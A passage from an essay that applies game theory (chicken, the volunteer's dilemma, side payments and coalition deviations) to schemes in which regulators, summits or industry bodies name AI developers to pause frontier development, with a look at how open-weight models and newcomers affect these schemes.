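| 10 | 4 | 67% | 86% |
| 7 | 1 | 58% | 81% |
| 10 | 1 | 47% | 50% |
| 13 | 1 | 41% | 47% |

Obedience fell when the gap between the roles grew and when refusing cost less. Players told to take the better role nearly always did.

Self-interest explains a little of the disobedience. When the worse role paid 1 and the better one 10 or 13, a few partners gave up the better role by mistake. In the rounds with automatic suggestions, this made refusing pay slightly more on average than accepting. But when one of the pair had asked for the suggestion in the 10-and-1 game, partners took the better role 98% of the time. Accepting the worse role then earned about 0.98 on average and refusing earned 0.18, yet half the players refused. Evidently, some people will give up money to stop someone else getting more.

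Anbarcı and colleagues model this by subtracting α times the other player's advantage from a player's payoff. In the running example, a named developer then gets 6 − 4α from holding back, and everyone gets 0 in the disaster, so the developer complies if α is below 1.5. If holding back meant giving up 8 of the 10 instead of 4, α would have to be below 0.25. In earlier estimates they cite, α is at or below 1 for about 90% of people, but at or below 0.5 for only 60%. Most people should therefore accept a sacrifice of 4 out of 10, but people would often refuse to give up 8.

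Pairs asked for a suggestion 78% of the time, and about as often in the most unequal games as in the others. They seem to have liked the lottery but not its result. Five developers could all sign up for a draw in good faith, and the loser could still refuse to yield. A company may care less than a student about a rival's gains, but its executives and its government may care a lot, as Japan's naval officers did.

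Unequal costs make fairness harder to define. *Equitable Burden-Sharing in “Take-One-for-the-Team” Situations* asked people to imagine 63 rounds of a three-player volunteer's dilemma. Everyone got 80 coins if somebody volunteered. Volunteering cost 10 coins for one player and 50 for either of the others.

| Who volunteers | Low-cost player earns | Each other player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
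| Low-cost player every time | 4,410 | 5,040 | 14,490 |
| Low-cost player 45 times, the others 9 each | 4,590 | 4,590 | 13,770 |
| Each player 21 times | 4,830 | 3,990 | 12,810 |

People preferred the schedule that equalised earnings, although it reduced the group's total earnings by 5%. They liked equal turns least. But if the low-cost player always volunteered and the others paid that player, each of the three could have 4,830.

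A designator should worry if a developer named to yield stops disputing the danger and starts complaining about what its rivals are getting. It should also worry after any round in which obeying brought no benefit. After such a round, subjects in the experiment by Anbarcı and colleagues were up to 30 percentage points less likely to accept the worse role.

### Payments that fail or backfire

Suppose two of the five developers must hold back. If each of the three racers pays 1.6, the two named developers receive 2.4 each and all five end up with 8.4. That removes the inequality and, depending on when the money is due, can also reduce how much the named developers have to trust each other.

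| What a named developer receives | Trust it needs in the other named developer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 2.4, only if disaster is averted | 0.32 |
| 2.4 for holding back, whatever the outcome | 0.16 |
| Just over 4, only if it holds back and the other refuses | None |

In the third row, holding back is worth 10p − 4 + 2.4 when the other developer complies with probability p, and racing is worth 0, so holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 0.16. The promise in the last row works like insurance. A government could offer it to both developers and would pay nothing if both complied. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes earlier work on outside payers who change behaviour this way, by promising payments they never have to make. But insurance would not make the burden fair, because the named developers would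 still get 6 and the racers 10.

Money promised "whatever the outcome" is worth little if it arrives after a disaster, so a third party should hold the racers' shares from the start, as with payments agreed at a summit. A bank could do this under a contract enforceable in both countries, or a regulator could if all the developers were in country X. An industry body would be a poor choice because its members include the payers.

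The contract also has to define what counts as holding back, and the Oversight Council's record suggests doing this before anyone is named. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had already trained the model, so it delayed only the release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a delay to training itself. Either kind of delay could count, depending on whether the danger comes from developing a model or releasing it. To avoid paying for a delay that would have happened anyway, the designator could require each developer to file its plans before the draw.

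Auditors could certify compliance. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired to monitor model safety would need broader duties to certify a pause. The developers paying for the pause should also have a say in who audits it.

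Players can also use payments to undermine the arrangement. Geffner and colleagues give an example in which one player in chicken pledges to pay the other a large sum if the pledger yields and the other doesn't. Yielding is now so expensive for the pledger that it will certainly go straight, so the other player has to yield and the pledger never pays.

The same trick works in the two-company version of the running example. If A pledges to pay B 7 whenever A holds back and B races, A would get −1 by holding back alone, so it races whatever B does. B then holds back. But if B makes the same pledge at the same time, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies do best to race whatever the other does, and both get 0.

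Geffner and colleagues propose that players make binding pledges in small, capped steps, and continue only while everyone agrees. A player who tries something hostile can then do little damage before the others stop. The researchers prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the greatest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the starting equilibrium. In the running example, each racer could pledge its 1.6 in four steps of 0.4. The proof shows that such an agreement can be stable, but it doesn't show that developers would find it, so the designator should propose the equal split as a default. The designator could also refuse any pledge that makes restraint less attractive to the developer making it.

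Late deposits are one warning sign. Another is a developer signing contracts with customers or investors that would penalise it heavily for pausing, since such contracts have the same effect as A's pledge.

### Newcomers and open-weight models

Suppose the world can survive three developers racing but not four. With five developers, A to E, two must hold back, and the agreement names A and B. If a sixth developer, F, starts racing outside the agreement, three must hold back. While C, D, E and F all race, A and B each get −4 by holding back and would get 0 by racing. Naming a third developer to hold back restores A and B's payoffs to 6 each.

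Until the designator does so, the other four are in a volunteer's dilemma over the vacant place. If they randomise while A and B hold back, disaster happens 29% of the time. The designator can avoid this by publishing in advance who is next in line. Unlike a reserve who steps in after a refusal, the person next in line gives A and B no reason to refuse, because they don't control when a newcomer arrives.

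F has little reason to join. If all six developers share the cost of three holding back, each gets 8. If F stays out and the other five share that cost, they each get 7.6 and F gets 10.

The most likely newcomers are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared these models with publicly available closed ones on an index of general capability. A closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before 3 December, and that of the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days before. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

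Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind the frontier in hacking ability, which may matter more for the danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

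If the leaders stopped and the others kept their pace, open-weight models would therefore reach the leaders' public level in roughly three to ten months. A one-year pause by a few leaders would last longer than any of these estimates. Catching up could take longer for two reasons. Raschka notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead larger. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay within a few months of the American ones partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Chinese developers would have less to copy if the leaders stopped improving.

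Restraint could still be useful after that, if the followers could match the leaders without overtaking them. But AISI points out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and that users can remove its safeguards. If the released model were dangerous enough to cause the disaster, the designator would have to restrain everyone who had downloaded it, which is impossible. Restraint by the leaders would then have provided only a few months to prepare defences.

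The designator should compare the gap with the time left on the designation. If an outsider could reach the dangerous level before the term ends, the designator should bring that developer into the arrangement or call on the reserve before the named developers decide their restraint is wasted.

### Several developers changing the deal

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone, but several might still gain by switching together. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of players can all gain this way. When everyone races with k = 2, for example, A and B can each go from 0 to 6 by holding back together, which helps everybody.

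When exactly k developers are holding back and every developer would lose 4 by doing so, a swap only moves that loss from one developer to another. If their losses differ, both can gain from a swap. For example, if A loses 4 by holding back and C would lose only 2, A could pay C 3 to take its place. A would then have 7 instead of 6, and C would have 11 instead of 10. The group would be just as safe if C's restraint worked as well as A's and everyone knew about the deal. If A were far ahead, or the others still expected A to hold back, the swap could be disastrous. A designator should therefore allow swaps only if it approves them and they are publicly announced.

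A group can also shift the burden onto the rest. Suppose all five players are rotating with k = 1, so that each averages 9.2 a round. After their first turns, A, B and C announce that from now on only D and E will take turns holding back. If everyone believes them, the new schedule is as stable as the old one, because D still does best to hold back when the other four race, and so does E. A, B and C now get 10 each a round, while D and E average 8.

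Requiring unanimous consent to change the rule would give D and E a veto, but A, B and C could still defy the rule. Geffner and colleagues note that a mediator who can act for the players, not just advise them, can make an arrangement resistant to deviations by groups. For example, the developers could authorise their cloud providers to limit each developer's computing power when its turn to yield came. The developers would have to give up control before the first turn, and any that owned their data centres would need another mechanism.

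Proposals to revise the schedule are most suspicious when they come from developers that have just finished their turns.

### When the game stops being chicken

A game can remain chicken even after a large rise in costs. *Coopshift (2026)*, which tests cooperation between language models, uses a volunteer's dilemma with costs ranging from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit. The cost in the running example starts at 40%. But at 87.5%, a volunteer keeps only an eighth of what the others get, so it may refuse because of the inequality long before the cost reaches 100%.

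A growing prize for racing can end the game of chicken. Suppose k = 1 and racing earns a developer an extra amount g, collected before any disaster. A named developer gets 6 by holding back and g by racing, so it races if g is above 6. If developers that hold back share the cost of 4 equally, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when g is between 6 and 9.2. Each developer gets 9.2 if all hold back and only g if all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. When g is above 9.2, every developer is better off if all race than if all hold back.

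A prize that the disaster would wipe out is less of a threat to the arrangement. A named developer that is certain to be pivotal would never collect the prize by racing. If the developer sees a 20% chance that somebody else would yield in its place, racing is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 20.

Selling shares can let owners collect early on a distant prize. In September, ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record public offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Leaders may also value their position for reasons other than money. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that believes this will count lost influence as a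 drawback of holding back.

Partial progress on safety can also undermine a designation. If better safeguards cut the chance of disaster without restraint from 100% to 30%, the named developer gains only 3 by holding back and still gives up 4. It would therefore refuse, although its restraint would be worth 15 to the five developers together. The designator would need to add a penalty or payment of more than 1.

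Warning signs include a jump in what investors will pay for a lead, and a named developer arguing that the danger has fallen. The developer might be right, so the designator should recalculate the payoffs at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a dispute.

### Three schemes under the same test

In three examples, each starting with k = 1, a different body designates who yields among the five developers. A regulator in country X names A, the leader, and imposes a guaranteed penalty of 5 for racing. A summit sets up a rotation, and an industry body draws lots once, but neither can impose penalties. In the third check, a newcomer raises k to 2.

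| Check | Regulator names the leader | Summit sets a rotation | Industry body draws lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair burden | Weak: A always bears the cost, and may sue | Strong if the cycle finishes, weak if it stops early | Mixed: equal odds, but the loser gets 6 and the others 10 |
| Compensation | Partial: B, C and E can pay A 1 each, but D is abroad and pays nothing | Needed mainly for those with early turns | Simple to calculate at 0.8 each, but a serious antitrust risk |
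| Newcomer | A still holds back, but in vain until the regulator names another developer | Fails until the governments agree on a new schedule | Fails until the body draws a second name, which it could do quickly |
| Joint deviation | Strong: developers cannot swap without the regulator | Weak: country X could press for D to take more turns | Weak if a majority can change the rule |
| Rising cost | Holds up to a cost of 15 | Holds up to 10, or higher if later rounds matter enough | Holds up to 10 |

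The regulator's penalty makes its scheme the hardest to break, but it also hides the scheme's failure. After the newcomer arrives, A gets −4 by holding back and −5 by racing, so it keeps complying even though the disaster will happen anyway. The summit and the industry body would see the failure because their named developer would start racing again. A regulator therefore needs to monitor developers outside its reach as closely as the one it has named.

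Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. Unanimous consent would protect the rotation and the lottery from a majority, but it would let any developer veto being named to yield when a newcomer arrived. To prevent that, the developers would have to agree on the order of reserves at the start, before any of them knew who would be next.
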